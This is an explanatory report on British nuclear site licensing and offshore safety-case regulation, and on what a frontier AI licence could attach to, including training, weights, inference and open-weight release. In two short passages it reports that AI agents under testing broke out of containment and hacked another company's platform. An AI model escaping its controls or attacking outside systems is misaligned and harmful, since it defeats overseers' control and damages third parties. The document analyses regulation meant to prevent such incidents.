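# British nuclear and offshore licensing, and what a frontier AI licence would attach to

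## What is installation-based licensing, and why do AI models raise a problem for it?

Installation-based licensing controls dangerous work by controlling the place where it happens. In Britain, nobody may build or run a nuclear reactor until a regulator has licensed a particular company to use a particular site for that purpose. At sea, nobody may operate an oil platform or drilling rig in waters under UK control until a regulator has accepted a written case for its safety. Both regimes tie the permission, the evidence of safety and the legal duties to a physical structure, which inspectors can visit and which its owner cannot send abroad electronically.

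A frontier AI model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of capability) is much harder to tie to one place. Its developer usually trains it outside Britain, stores it as a set of files, copies those files between data centres and answers users' requests from whichever one suits. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), says that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since it has its head office in London but a US parent. As of early December 2026, Britain has no frontier AI licence, meaning a permission required to train, use or supply such a model. The committee reported in November that the country lacks any legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The government,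 replying to a separate parliamentary report on AI and human rights, made no commitment to an AI Bill, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

### The five parts of a licence

To license an activity, Parliament first bans it for everyone, then empowers a regulator to lift the ban for a named person on stated conditions. Driving licences and nuclear site licences both work this way. Anyone drafting such a ban has to specify five things: what the licence attaches to, who holds it, what connection with the UK is required, when someone needs permission, and the penalty for acting without it. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* specifies all five in its first few sections.

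The object is the thing or activity that the ban covers. In the 1965 Act, it is the use of a site to install or operate a nuclear reactor, or another installation of a kind listed in regulations. The Act excludes reactors in a means of transport, such as a submarine, and since September 2024 it has also excluded fusion power plants, under an exception that Parliament added. The object needs careful drafting because a company needs to know whether the ban covers its project before it spends money. If the object is vague, the licence is a bad one even when everyone agrees that the main cases are dangerous.

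The holder receives the permission and is responsible for what happens under it. Only a body corporate, in practice a company, can hold a nuclear site licence, and it cannot transfer the licence. The restriction makes sense because the regulator assesses the organisation as well as the installation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has regulated nuclear sites in Great Britain since 2014. Its guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), says that an applicant must show it has the organisational capability to manage safety on the site.

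Lawyers use "connection with the UK" to mean the fact that brings a person, thing or act within British law. For a reactor, that fact is its site. EDF, a French state-owned company, needs a British licence for its reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk but not for its reactors in Normandy. Since September 2024 the Act has also expressly covered sites in or under the UK's territorial sea.

The company needs its licence early, because the 1965 Act bans installing a reactor without a licence as well as operating one. ONR takes installation to begin with the first construction work that bears on nuclear safety, typically the pouring of the first structural concrete, because bad foundations could endanger the reactor years later when it is running. After granting the licence, ONR can still require the licensee to get its agreement before each major stage, a practice known as permissioning. Sizewell C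 Ltd, for example, has a licence for the new power station it is building next to the existing ones in Suffolk. ONR could still make the company seek permission before nuclear-related construction and again before later construction and commissioning stages, according to *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C*, as relayed by the BEC Business Cluster, a business network.

In England and Wales, a person who uses a site without a licence faces up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. If someone breaches a licence condition, the licensee commits an offence, and so does that person if they have duties on the site. ONR can revoke the licence at any time, but the company must still follow any directions ONR gives while radiation from anything on the site could harm people or property.

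The site's location defines the boundary of what is licensed and connects it to the UK. It also means that a company that breaks the rules has property worth billions of pounds in the country, which makes the threat of punishment believable.

The five parts help to tell a licence from other kinds of regulation, such as the AI amendment that the government put forward on 19 October 2026 to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the Bill as upcoming. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Miller, in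 *Cyber security*, writing from a firm that monitors AI agents (AI systems that take actions on their own), described a narrower power to gather information when an incident comes from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* is closer to Miller's account, giving the amendment's purpose as learning how AI security incidents occur and preventing repeats. On either reading, the amendment would not create a licence, because it contains no ban for a regulator to lift and a developer could train, use and sell a model without asking anyone first.

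### Safety cases and reasonable practicability

In both the nuclear and offshore regimes, the operator has to supply a safety case to get the ban lifted. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting.

For example, a reactor operator might claim that the fuel will stay under water if a cooling pump fails. Its argument is that a second pump, on a separate power supply, will start within seconds. The evidence might include test records, failure rates for that type of pump, and calculations of how quickly the water would boil away. An inspector can challenge any part of this. If the two pumps' cables run through the same room, for instance, a single fire could disable both pumps, and the argument fails.

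According to ONR's page *Nuclear site licensing*, every nuclear site licence carries a standard set of 36 conditions, which include duties to produce and review safety cases. The safety case becomes more detailed as the project advances. The applicant needs a report showing that the site is suitable to get the licence, and a fuller pre-construction safety report before starting construction that matters for nuclear safety. ONR's guidance to its inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Permissioning*, calls the regime "predominantly non-prescriptive", meaning that the operator mostly chooses how to make the plant safe and has to justify the choice. This flexibility is much of the appeal of safety cases for people who think about AI, because the technology changes too fast for a detailed rulebook to still be right two years later.

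Offshore, the regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, acting with the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister. HSE's page on offshore *Safety cases* lists two sets of regulations, from 2005 and 2015, that aim to reduce the risks to offshore workers from major accident hazards, such as explosions and large fires. HSE assesses each safety case against published principles before deciding whether to accept it. Offshore installations have no document equivalent to the nuclear site licence. A separate licence covers the right to extract the oil, but for safety purposes, acceptance of the safety case lifts the ban.

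Both regimes require the operator to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, a phrase older than either regulator. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him, the Court of Appeal explained that the phrase requires comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to remove it, in money, time and trouble. The operator may leave out a precaution only if it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so if the two are close, it must take the precaution. The test itself sets no fixed threshold of acceptable danger, and what it requires can change when a precaution becomes cheaper or the risk turns out to be larger than people thought.

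Both ideas depend on knowing the setting. The operator at Sizewell knows how many people live nearby, which way the wind usually blows and who has access to the site. It can price a second pump and estimate what the pump would prevent. For an AI model, the equivalent facts are who will use it, for what, with which tools and behind which safeguards. A developer may know some of these for its own service, but almost none for a copy that a stranger is running. The Commons committee makes the related point that frontier AI, unlike conventional tools, can serve many purposes.

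### How developers make and use a frontier model

A model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. In a training run, a developer feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data, and a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, write working code or refuse certain requests. For a frontier model, this takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in a data centre, a building full of computers with the power supply and cooling they need. Training at this scale is therefore physical, visible and expensive, and it is the stage at which a frontier model most resembles something an inspector could find.

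Training produces the model's weights, which are numbers stored as ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who has the files and enough suitable chips can run the model without the training data, the original data centre or the developer's help.

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. It happens wherever the model's weights are loaded, and the user can be anywhere. When a user in Leeds types a request into a website, chips in a data centre compute a reply and send it back, while the weights stay there. The user usually doesn't know which country the data centre is in, and the developer can send the next request to one in another country.

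Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. Other people can then run the model on their own machines, retrain it, strip out its safeguards and pass it on without any further contact with the developer. The committee found that such models are difficult to control after release. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, reports evidence to MPs that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. The nuclear regime has no similar problem. ONR can order a licensee to shut down a reactor, whereas a developer has no way to withdraw an open-weight model.

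Developers also use models inside the company, often before the public can reach them. Engineers use them to write code or run experiments, and testers probe what they can do. This internal use can put people outside the company at risk. In the summer of 2026, as Miller recounts, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, without any customer being involved. The committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release among ten gaps in the UK's framework, and it wants new safeguards to apply during development as well as after release.

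### Texas, California and Ireland

An invented example combines these points, and later sections return to it. A US company trains a frontier model in a data centre in Texas. Its staff use the model internally in California. It then sells access to users in Britain, whose requests go to a data centre in Ireland. Months later, it publishes a smaller open-weight version that anyone can download.

| What the company does | Where it happens | What is in Britain |
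|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | Texas | Nothing |
| Uses the model internally | California | Nothing |
| Answers British users' requests | Ireland | The users, their devices and the replies they receive |
| Publishes a smaller open-weight version | Online | Any copies that people in Britain download |

The facts leave open whether the company has an office in London, as several US developers do.

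Unlike Sizewell, the example does not fit the five parts of a licence well. Two large buildings would make a good object, but neither is in the UK. The company is an obvious holder for the original model, but a much less obvious one for a copy of the open-weight version on a stranger's computer in Manchester. Training and internal use, the stages at which a regulator could stop a dangerous model before it reached the public, involve nothing in Britain. The first British connection comes when the service opens or the weights go online, and by then the company has been using the model for some time.

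A licence is still legally possible, because Parliament can pass laws about conduct abroad if it makes that intention clear, and it sometimes does. Whether a foreign company would have to comply in practice is a separate question. A British licence could attach to the data centre, the model itself, the developer, or the supply to users in Britain.

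## What does a nuclear site licence attach to?

A nuclear site licence names a company, a piece of land and the installations that the company may put there. The land matters most, because the ban in section 1 of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 is on using a site, and ONR grants the licence "in respect of the site". A company can own a reactor design and employ hundreds of reactor engineers in Britain without a licence, and needs one only when it wants to build on a particular piece of land.

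### Which installations need a licence

In a reactor, heavy atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Section 26 of the Act, which ONR summarises in its guide for applicants, defines a reactor as any plant designed or adapted to produce atomic energy by this fission process, through a controlled chain reaction that can continue without an additional source of neutrons. The definition has no minimum size, so a small research reactor needs a licence just as a large power station does. It still works despite large changes in reactor design since 1965, because the test is whether the chain reaction can sustain itself. "Frontier AI model" has no equivalent fixed test, since what counts as the frontier depends on how good the best models are that year.

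Regulations from 1971 list the other installations that need a licence. They include plants that make fuel from enriched uranium or plutonium, process used fuel, or produce isotopes for medicine and industry, as well as stores for nuclear fuel. The list also includes devices that contain enriched uranium or plutonium and need an additional source of neutrons to keep a chain reaction going, although these aren't reactors.

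Ministers can add to the list without a new Act, but section 1 limits them to installations for producing or using atomic energy, for related processes that can give off radiation, and for handling nuclear fuel or bulk quantities of other radioactive matter from the fuel industry. The government plans to use this power for a geological disposal facility, a deep underground repository for the most radioactive waste. Parliament didn't define "bulk quantities", so ONR has published its own numerical interpretation to help companies work out whether a waste store needs a licence.

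The Act's exception for fusion plants applies to a whole site, so a company would lose the exception if it put a fission reactor on the same site as its fusion machine.

Under section 2, a company needs a permit as well as a site licence, usually from the Secretary of State, to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium or uranium from irradiated material. These processes can yield material for weapons. Parliament wrote even this requirement as a ban on using "any site" for these purposes without a permit.

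### The land inside the red line

ONR wants the site boundary to be unambiguous. The applicant submits a map, which becomes part of the licence. The map marks the boundary in colour, usually red, and shows grid lines, underground workings and the Land Registry numbers of the plots the applicant owns or leases. The site should normally be one continuous area, and its boundary shouldn't cut through a building or car park if that would make access harder to control. For most sites the boundary also runs straight down, so the licence covers buried structures and radioactive material in the ground. A waste repository could extend far beyond its surface buildings, perhaps under the seabed, so ONR expects to define its boundary in three dimensions.

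Three nuclear power stations stand side by side at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast, each licensed to a different company. Nuclear Restoration Services holds the licence for the closed A station, EDF Energy for B, and Sizewell C Ltd for the new one. ONR can also treat neighbouring installations as one site, for example when only a public road separates them.

The applicant has to defend its choice of land in a site justification report, which covers the geology, the size of the site, local hazards such as flooding, and the number of people living nearby. The report has to show that the installation could be built and run safely on that site, and ONR must find it adequate before granting the licence.

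The company also needs secure rights over the land for as long as the licence is likely to last. ONR prefers it to own the site, but will usually accept a lease that gives it exclusive occupation and control. A power reactor might run for 60 years or more, and decommissioning can take several further decades, or longer if the company waits for the radioactivity to fall. ONR therefore warns that a company may need rights over a power station's land for several hundred years.

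Once the licence is granted, several of its conditions protect the site boundary. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces them. Condition 2 requires the licensee to keep unauthorised people out and to mark the boundary with fences or other suitable means. Condition 3 forbids the licensee to transfer its freehold, or assign its lease, in any part of the site without ONR's consent. Condition 16 requires an up-to-date plan showing every building or plant that might affect safety.

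Other conditions control the movement of nuclear matter across the site boundary. The licensee must have adequate arrangements for bringing nuclear matter onto the site, and it needs ONR's consent to send most nuclear matter anywhere in the UK other than to another site covered by the Act. It must also record what it sent, to whom and when, and keep the record for 30 years, or for 50 if the consignment is lost or stolen.

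The site boundary limits what the licence permits more strictly than it limits the licensee's safety duties. For example, a reactor may rely on a sea wall half a mile up the coast. The wall can stay outside the licensed site, but if the safety case depends on it, ONR expects evidence as good as it would for a wall on the site. The licensee would normally make an agreement with whoever maintains the wall, and must act if the wall's condition could affect safety.

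### The company that holds the licence

The Act itself requires only that the holder be a body corporate, but ONR has added much more through policy. It presumes that the applicant will be a UK-based organisation, and tells any company that isn't to seek advice early. An applicant owned by another company must show that it will be the "controlling mind" on the site, with independent authority and responsibility there. The parent can provide money and have a role in strategy, but it can't run the reactor through a subsidiary that just follows its orders. The London subsidiary of a US AI developer might struggle to pass a similar test, since the parent would normally hold the model and decide what happens to it.

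To be a controlling mind, the licensee needs people who understand the plant. ONR requires a "design authority", a formally designated group inside the company that knows why the plant is designed as it is and the limits within which it can run safely. The company that designed the reactor can support this group under a formal arrangement, and a parent company can provide a central technical team. The licensee must still be able to specify such work and judge the result, which ONR calls being an "intelligent customer". Its own design authority must approve every design decision and change.

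Condition 36 requires the licensee to have adequate financial and human resources to operate the site safely. The licensee keeps a record of the posts and skills it needs, known as the nuclear baseline, and assesses any reorganisation against it. Before granting a licence, ONR asks the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero to look into the applicant's finances, typically including its insurance and any decommissioning funding plan it needs.

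Condition 13 also requires the licensee to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operations. If the licensee intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and explain why. Directors and managers have a personal reason to take the advice seriously, because a court can convict them individually if the company commits a health and safety offence through their neglect.

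ONR also keeps track of who owns the licensee. The licensee must report any change of 5% or more in its ownership or control within 10 days of learning about it, and must also report smaller changes if the new owner can appoint someone to the board. ONR then has 5 days to tell the department.

### When the site, the plant or the operator changes

A nuclear site licence has no expiry date, but it covers only the arrangement that ONR assessed. If that arrangement changes materially, ONR relicenses the site by revoking the old licence and granting a new one at the same time, so that the site is never without a licensee. Relicensing takes a few months in simple cases and can take more than a year for a new type of installation.

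A change of operator always requires a new licence, because licences cannot be transferred. The incoming company must apply for its own, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses its organisation as it would for a new site. ONR expects the company to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first, because they know the plant. It may also ask for "shadow working", a period in which the applicant follows its own procedures as if it already held the licence, while ONR checks how well they work.

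Adding a type of installation that the licence doesn't cover is usually harder. ONR has to assess the design and safety case of the new plant, much as it would for a new site. If the company only wants more land, it must show that it has secure rights over the extra plot and that the plot suits its intended use. If two neighbouring licensees want to move a strip of land from one site to the other, both need new licences on the same day.

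A nuclear site licence is easier to police than a licence covering a company's activities in general, because an inspector can compare its map, list of installations and company name with what is on the ground.

### How the safety case works through the licence

The licence gives a company permission to use the site, but it doesn't show that the reactor is safe. ONR sees advantages in granting the licence before the pre-construction safety report exists, because its conditions then apply while the company completes the design and writes the safety case.

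Section 4 of the Act requires ONR to attach whatever conditions it thinks necessary or desirable for safety, in normal running and in an accident. ONR can add, change or remove conditions at any time, so it can tighten the rules on an old site without going back to Parliament. Of the 36 standard conditions, those below connect the licence most closely to the safety case.

| Condition | Subject | What it governs |
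|---|---|---|
| 14 | Safety documentation | How the licensee produces and checks safety cases, from design to decommissioning |
| 15 | Periodic review | Regular reassessment of those safety cases, typically every ten years |
| 19 | Construction or installation of new plant | Building work |
| 20 | Modification to design of plant under construction | Design changes during building |
| 21 | Commissioning | Testing and bringing the plant into use |
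| 22 | Modification or experiment on existing plant | Changes and trials after the plant exists |
| 23 | Operating rules | The limits within which the plant must run |
| 36 | Organisational capability | Staff, money and changes to the organisation |

Most conditions leave the method to the licensee. Condition 14, for example, requires it to make and carry out "adequate arrangements" for producing and assessing safety cases. The licensee writes its own procedures, and ONR may select any part of them for approval. Once ONR has approved a part, the licensee can't change it without further approval. The company's own procedure thus becomes binding without the government having to draft detailed regulations for that plant.

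The licence conditions also let ONR set hold points, which are stages that need its agreement. Under Condition 4, for example, ONR can require the licensee to get its consent before bringing nuclear matter for a new installation onto the site for the first time. At a hold point, the licensee sends ONR the part of the safety case that covers the next stage. If ONR finds it adequate, the work goes ahead.

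### One reactor from application to delicensing

Suppose Estuary Power, an invented company, wants to build one reactor on the English coast. It buys the land and starts talking to ONR well before it applies for a licence. Its chosen reactor has already been through generic design assessment, a voluntary British review of the design, so the company can build on the safety case from that review. It still has to address anything specific to its site.

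By the time it applies, Estuary Power needs working procedures for eight "building block" conditions, which include safety documentation, organisational capability, training, record keeping, staff qualifications and the nuclear safety committee. It can develop procedures for the other conditions later. Its application includes the map, the site justification report, proof of its rights over the land, a description of the reactor and plans for radioactive waste and decommissioning.

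ONR consults the Environment Agency, as section 3 of the Act requires, and won't normally grant a licence unless the agency expects to be able to issue its own permits. The Chief Nuclear Inspector, who heads ONR, makes the decision. If the inspector refuses, Estuary Power has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask ONR to review how the decision was reached, ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, or fix the problems and apply again.

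Estuary Power gets its licence while the site is still an empty field. It may already have cleared the ground, since work that doesn't affect nuclear safety can start without a licence, under HSE's supervision. It still needs separate planning consent. Because the reactor will supply electricity, the company also needs the Secretary of State to approve its funded decommissioning programme, which is its plan for paying to clean up the site. Until then, it can't use the site for anything that requires the licence.

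The first hold point typically comes before the first structural concrete is poured for a building that matters to nuclear safety. Estuary Power must submit its pre-construction safety report at this point. Years later, ONR requires further safety reports before it allows commissioning, when engineers test the systems and bring fuel onto the site. Another hold point comes before first criticality, when the chain reaction first sustains itself.

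Once the reactor is running, the safety case sets its operating rules, such as the highest temperature the fuel may reach. Estuary Power reviews the whole case about every ten years. Between reviews, it must manage any significant modification under condition 22, and ONR can put a hold point on the modification if it is important enough.

The licence stays in force after the reactor shuts down and throughout decommissioning, which can take several decades. Estuary Power leaves the regime only after ONR has both revoked the licence and given written notice that nothing on the site poses a danger from radiation any longer. The notice ends what the Act calls the period of responsibility. ONR prefers to take both steps at once. If it revoked the licence first, it could still give the company directions about radiation, but these are less flexible than licence conditions.

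The Act also currently allows Estuary Power to surrender its licence. Its responsibility would still continue until ONR gives the notice or one of a few rarer events occurs, such as the grant of a new licence for the site. ONR strongly discourages surrender, and expects a provision of the Energy Act 2023 to abolish the option once in force.

After delicensing, HSE takes over as the workplace safety regulator, but the site stays on a public list, with a map, for at least 30 years.

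### Who pays if radiation escapes

The boundary also determines who pays for an accident. Under section 7 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, the licensee must ensure that nuclear matter on its site doesn't injure anyone, damage other people's property or significantly harm the environment. Liability is strict, so someone hurt by a release doesn't have to prove that the licensee was careless. The licensee must pay even if the cause was a natural disaster that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but not if it was an enemy attack in an armed conflict.

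With a few exceptions, the licensee is also the only party that victims can sue. If a faulty valve causes a radioactive release, they claim against the licensee, not the valve's manufacturer. They don't need to work out which of several hundred suppliers was at fault, and the suppliers don't each need to insure against a nuclear accident.

Whether someone receives compensation can depend on where the site boundary is. If a contractor brings a crane onto the site to help build the reactor, the Act treats the crane as the licensee's property, so its owner can't claim under the Act if an accident contaminates it. If the crane were parked across the road, it would count as someone else's property. People can claim for up to 30 years for personal injury and up to 10 years for most other losses. ONR therefore wants maps to keep showing land that has left the licensed site, in another colour, for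 at least 30 years.

The Act caps total liability for any one accident. For most sites the cap started at 700 million euros and rises by 100 million a year until it reaches 1,200 million. Regulations can set lower caps of 70 million or 160 million for particular sites. If valid claims exceed the cap, public money can cover the excess, up to a higher limit.

The licensee must have insurance, or some other approved way of paying claims. Cover normally has to be in place when ONR grants the licence. With the Secretary of State's consent, cover can start later, for instance when fuel first arrives, because a building site without nuclear material can do little nuclear damage.

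Under the Act, a licensee's liability can follow nuclear material after it leaves the site. If thieves took used fuel from the site and it injured someone 50 miles away, the licensee would normally still be liable. This duty lasts until, for example, another operator covered by the regime takes charge of the material. The permission a licence gives doesn't follow the material in this way and remains tied to the land.

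### The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce published its recommendations in November 2025. When ONR reissued its licensing guide in April 2026, it called them wide-ranging and said the government's response could significantly change the overall regulation of new nuclear projects. Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief executive, wrote in the guide that the Taskforce had found areas where ONR could be more ambitious and efficient. ONR said it would revise the licensing process as changes took effect and announce any interim changes on its website.

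Under the Atlantic Partnership for Advanced Nuclear Energy, Britain and the United States have also committed to deploying new power stations faster in both countries, partly by cutting the time it takes to get a site licence. ONR already takes foreign regulators' assessments into account when it reviews a design.

ONR's April guide still required a suitable site, a capable company and a licence before nuclear construction could begin. Section 1 of the Act, as it stood on 8 May 2026, still banned the unlicensed use of a site.

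## What does an offshore safety case attach to?

An offshore safety case attaches to an installation, meaning a structure in certain waters that serves one of a list of purposes. A company has to write the case and follow it, but if another company takes over the installation, the accepted case carries over, whereas a nuclear site needs a new licence whenever its operator changes.

The safety case requirement came out of the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, in which explosions and fire destroyed a North Sea platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator or owner of every offshore installation be required to prepare a safety case and submit it for acceptance. HSE describes this as the central recommendation of his report. Ministers introduced regulations to implement it in 1992 and replaced them in 2005. Most offshore work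 now comes under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which also implemented an EU directive.

### What counts as an installation

The 2015 Regulations take their definition of an installation from 1995 regulations on managing offshore sites. A similar definition appears in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (Application outside Great Britain) Order 2013*, which extends general workplace safety law offshore. The purposes listed in the Order include drilling for minerals and extracting them through a well, storing gas under the seabed, carrying things by pipe, and housing the people who work on such structures. A structure counts before, during and after its working life, so a platform stays within the regime after its oil runs out.

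Whether an offshore structure needs a safety case depends on its purpose as well as its location. The 2013 Order applies the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to both oil platforms and offshore wind farms. Only the platforms need a safety case, even where the two are close together, because generating electricity from wind isn't on the list of activities that require one.

The Order excludes any structure with a permanent, always usable link to dry land. It also excludes a mobile rig that is out of use, until someone starts moving it towards its next job.

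Pipelines aren't installations either, but the 1995 regulations treat the last 500 metres of a pipeline connected to a platform as part of the platform. HSE's 2006 *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, written for the 2005 regulations, adds that a safety case must take account of equipment further away if the platform's safety depends on it, just as the evidence for a nuclear site must cover a sea wall outside the site. The safety case must also consider other installations on the same pipeline network. On Piper Alpha, oil from neighbouring platforms kept feeding the fire.

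### The operator, the owner and the licensee

The law places the safety duties on a duty holder. For a production installation, such as an oil platform, this is the operator. For any other installation, such as a drilling rig or a floating hotel for workers, it is the owner, which the 2015 Regulations define as whoever controls the installation's operation or is entitled to control it. A drilling rig can bring up oil for up to 90 days to test a well without becoming a production installation.

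The separate petroleum licence, which covers an area of seabed, may belong to yet another company. The Regulations require this licensee to check that its operator is capable, and to take all reasonable steps to make sure the operator carries out its duties. If the safety regulator decides that an operator is no longer capable, it must immediately tell the authority that grants petroleum licences.

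When a new company takes over as duty holder, the Regulations treat everything its predecessor did to comply as if the new company had done it. The new company may still have to revise the safety case, because the case describes how its predecessor managed safety and the new one may do this differently.

### How the 1974 Act reaches the sea

The ban on operating without an accepted safety case covers "external waters". These are the territorial sea next to Great Britain, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, and the parts of the continental shelf that the UK has designated under the Continental Shelf Act 1964. The shelf is the seabed beyond the territorial sea, where most of the big North Sea platforms stand. Estuaries and other internal waters remain under the 2005 regulations, according to HSE's guidance on the 2015 Regulations.

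The 1974 Act, Britain's main workplace safety law, was written for work in Great Britain, but section 84 lets the government extend it elsewhere by an Order in Council, a form of legislation that ministers draft and the monarch formally approves. The 2013 Order does this for listed premises and activities. It applies most of the Act to offshore installations, work on them, and work connected with them, including work done from a ship alongside, but not to towing them. The 2015 Regulations apply outside Great Britain wherever the Order has extended the Act.

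Article 13 of the Order applies the Act to individuals of any nationality and to companies wherever they are incorporated. Article 12 allows an offence to be tried anywhere in Great Britain, as if it had happened there. A Norwegian company that broke the rules 100 miles offshore could therefore be tried in Aberdeen.

International law gives Britain rights over the continental shelf's resources beyond 12 miles, and jurisdiction over the installations that exploit them, although Britain doesn't own the sea there. Parliament's power to regulate that far offshore therefore rests on a claim that other countries accept, and Britain has no comparable claim over a data centre in Texas.

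### A production platform from design to dismantling

Suppose Longshore Oil, an invented company, plans a production platform 100 miles east of Aberdeen. It holds the petroleum licence and will operate the platform itself.

Longshore first deals with the safety regulator when it sends a design notification under regulation 15. For oil and gas, the regulator is the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and a government body, the Offshore Petroleum Regulator for Environment and Decommissioning. Longshore must send the notification before it submits its plan for developing the oil field, and early enough to take account of anything the regulator raises within three months.

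The regulator must reply with comments or say that it has none, but it doesn't approve the design. Until 2006, operators had to submit a safety case for the design as well. According to HSE's 2006 principles, the notification that replaced it needs no acceptance. Longshore can therefore build the whole platform without safety permission, at the risk of owning an expensive structure that it can't use.

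Before completing the design, Longshore must also set up a verification scheme under regulation 9. Longshore records every part of the platform whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, and every part meant to prevent or limit one. The Regulations call these parts "safety and environmental-critical elements" and expressly include computer programmes, such as the software that shuts valves when a detector finds gas. An independent verifier examines and tests these elements, checks the design documents and looks at work in progress. Nobody may verify anything they have been responsible for.

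The verifier reports its findings, and any breach of the scheme, to Longshore, which must take appropriate action and record what it did. The scheme therefore depends on the company's willingness to act on bad news from a firm it selected itself, although the regulator can ask to see the verifier's view of a material change. The scheme must continue for as long as the platform exists.

The words "computer programmes" mean that the offshore regime already covers some software, and could cover an AI model. If Longshore used a model to control the pressure in its wells, and a failure could cause a blowout, the verifier would have to examine the model along with the valves, wherever the developer was. But the duty would fall on Longshore, and would concern only the model's job on that platform. The developer could sell the same model to a thousand other customers without coming under the Regulations.

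Under regulation 16, the safety case must show that Longshore has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and assessed how likely each accident is and what it would do, and that suitable measures control the risk. The assessment must cover the limits that weather and the seabed place on safe operation. The case must also show that Longshore's management system is good enough to keep it within the law and to control its contractors, and that someone sufficiently independent of that system audits it. Under HSE's principles, the case should be self-contained, so a company can't just refer the assessor to another file for an essential part of the argument. It should also consider possible further precautions and explain which are reasonably practicable.

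Longshore must submit the case at least six months before it starts operating, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period. Under the 2015 Regulations, operation starts when the company first uses the platform to drill a well that might release petroleum, or first brings petroleum aboard, whichever is earlier. The ban on operating without an accepted case therefore takes effect when the main hazard arises. Breaking the ban is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

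Once the regulator has accepted the case, regulation 28 requires Longshore to follow the procedures in it that may affect people's safety or the environment. The company has in effect written rules for itself that a court can enforce. It has a defence for not following a procedure if doing so would have been worse for people's safety in the circumstances and there was no time to revise the case.

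Drilling another well doesn't reopen the case. The company in charge of the well sends a separate notification, usually 21 days ahead, and can't start if the regulator objects. Under regulation 24, though, the regulator must accept any revision that makes a material change to the case before the revision takes effect. Longshore must normally submit it at least three months ahead and ask the verifier to comment on the change. Moving a production platform to a new location always counts as material, because the regulator accepted the case for the old location. The steel, crew and software might be the same, but the water depth, weather and neighbours may differ.

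Longshore must thoroughly review the case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* says that an accepted revision between reviews doesn't restart the five years, and that the case "exists for the lifetime of the installation". HSE allows only one safety case at a time for each installation.

If the regulator is no longer satisfied with an accepted case, it can direct Longshore to revise it, giving reasons and at least 28 days to do so. If it then rejects the revisions, it can suspend the case under regulation 25, and Longshore must stop operating until the regulator lifts the suspension. Under regulation 26, the regulator can stop operation immediately by notifying Longshore that the measures in its safety case for preventing or limiting a major accident are insufficient. Longshore can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the ban stays in force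 meanwhile. The appeal is slightly odd, because for oil and gas the Secretary of State is also half of the regulator.

At the end of the platform's life, Longshore must revise the safety case to cover dismantling and get the revisions accepted before the work starts.

| | Nuclear site | Oil production platform |
|---|---|---|
| What the ban covers | Using a site to install or operate a reactor | Operating the platform in external waters |
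| When the company first needs permission | Before construction that bears on nuclear safety | Before oil might be released or comes aboard |
| Form of the safety permission | Site licence, then agreement at hold points | Acceptance of the safety case |
| Right to use the place | Ownership or lease of the land | Petroleum licence for the seabed |
| Change of company | New licence | Accepted case carries over |
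| Challenging a refusal | Internal review or the courts | Appeal to the Secretary of State |

### Why a major accident has a location

The safety case has to deal with major accidents, which the 2015 Regulations define mostly by what happens on the installation. A fire, explosion, loss of well control, release of a dangerous substance, major structural damage or loss of stability counts if it kills or seriously injures people on the installation or working in connection with it, or has significant potential to. The definition also includes failures of divers' life support, trapped divers, and any other work event that kills or seriously injures at least five such people.

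For most purposes, the Regulations treat a normally unattended platform as if people were aboard, so removing the crew doesn't take a platform outside the definition.

Harm further away is covered through major environmental incidents, which count only if they result from one of the other events, such as an explosion or structural failure. An oil slick may reach a beach 200 miles away, but it starts at a charted structure. Longshore can work outwards from facts it knows, including how much oil is aboard, at what pressure, and how far the sleeping quarters are from the gas.

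A frontier AI model could cause serious harm without anything going wrong at the place where it runs. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the damage was to another company's systems, and an inspector at the data centre would have seen nothing unusual. Parliament could define a major AI accident by the scale of the harm, but a definition limited to people on or near an installation would leave out most of the harms Parliament is worried about.

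### Adding carbon storage and hydrogen to the list

On 6 April 2026 the regime expanded to cover offshore hydrogen production and carbon capture, utilisation and storage, which includes injecting carbon dioxide into rock under the seabed. HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* tells companies in both industries to produce safety cases where the offshore regulations require them.

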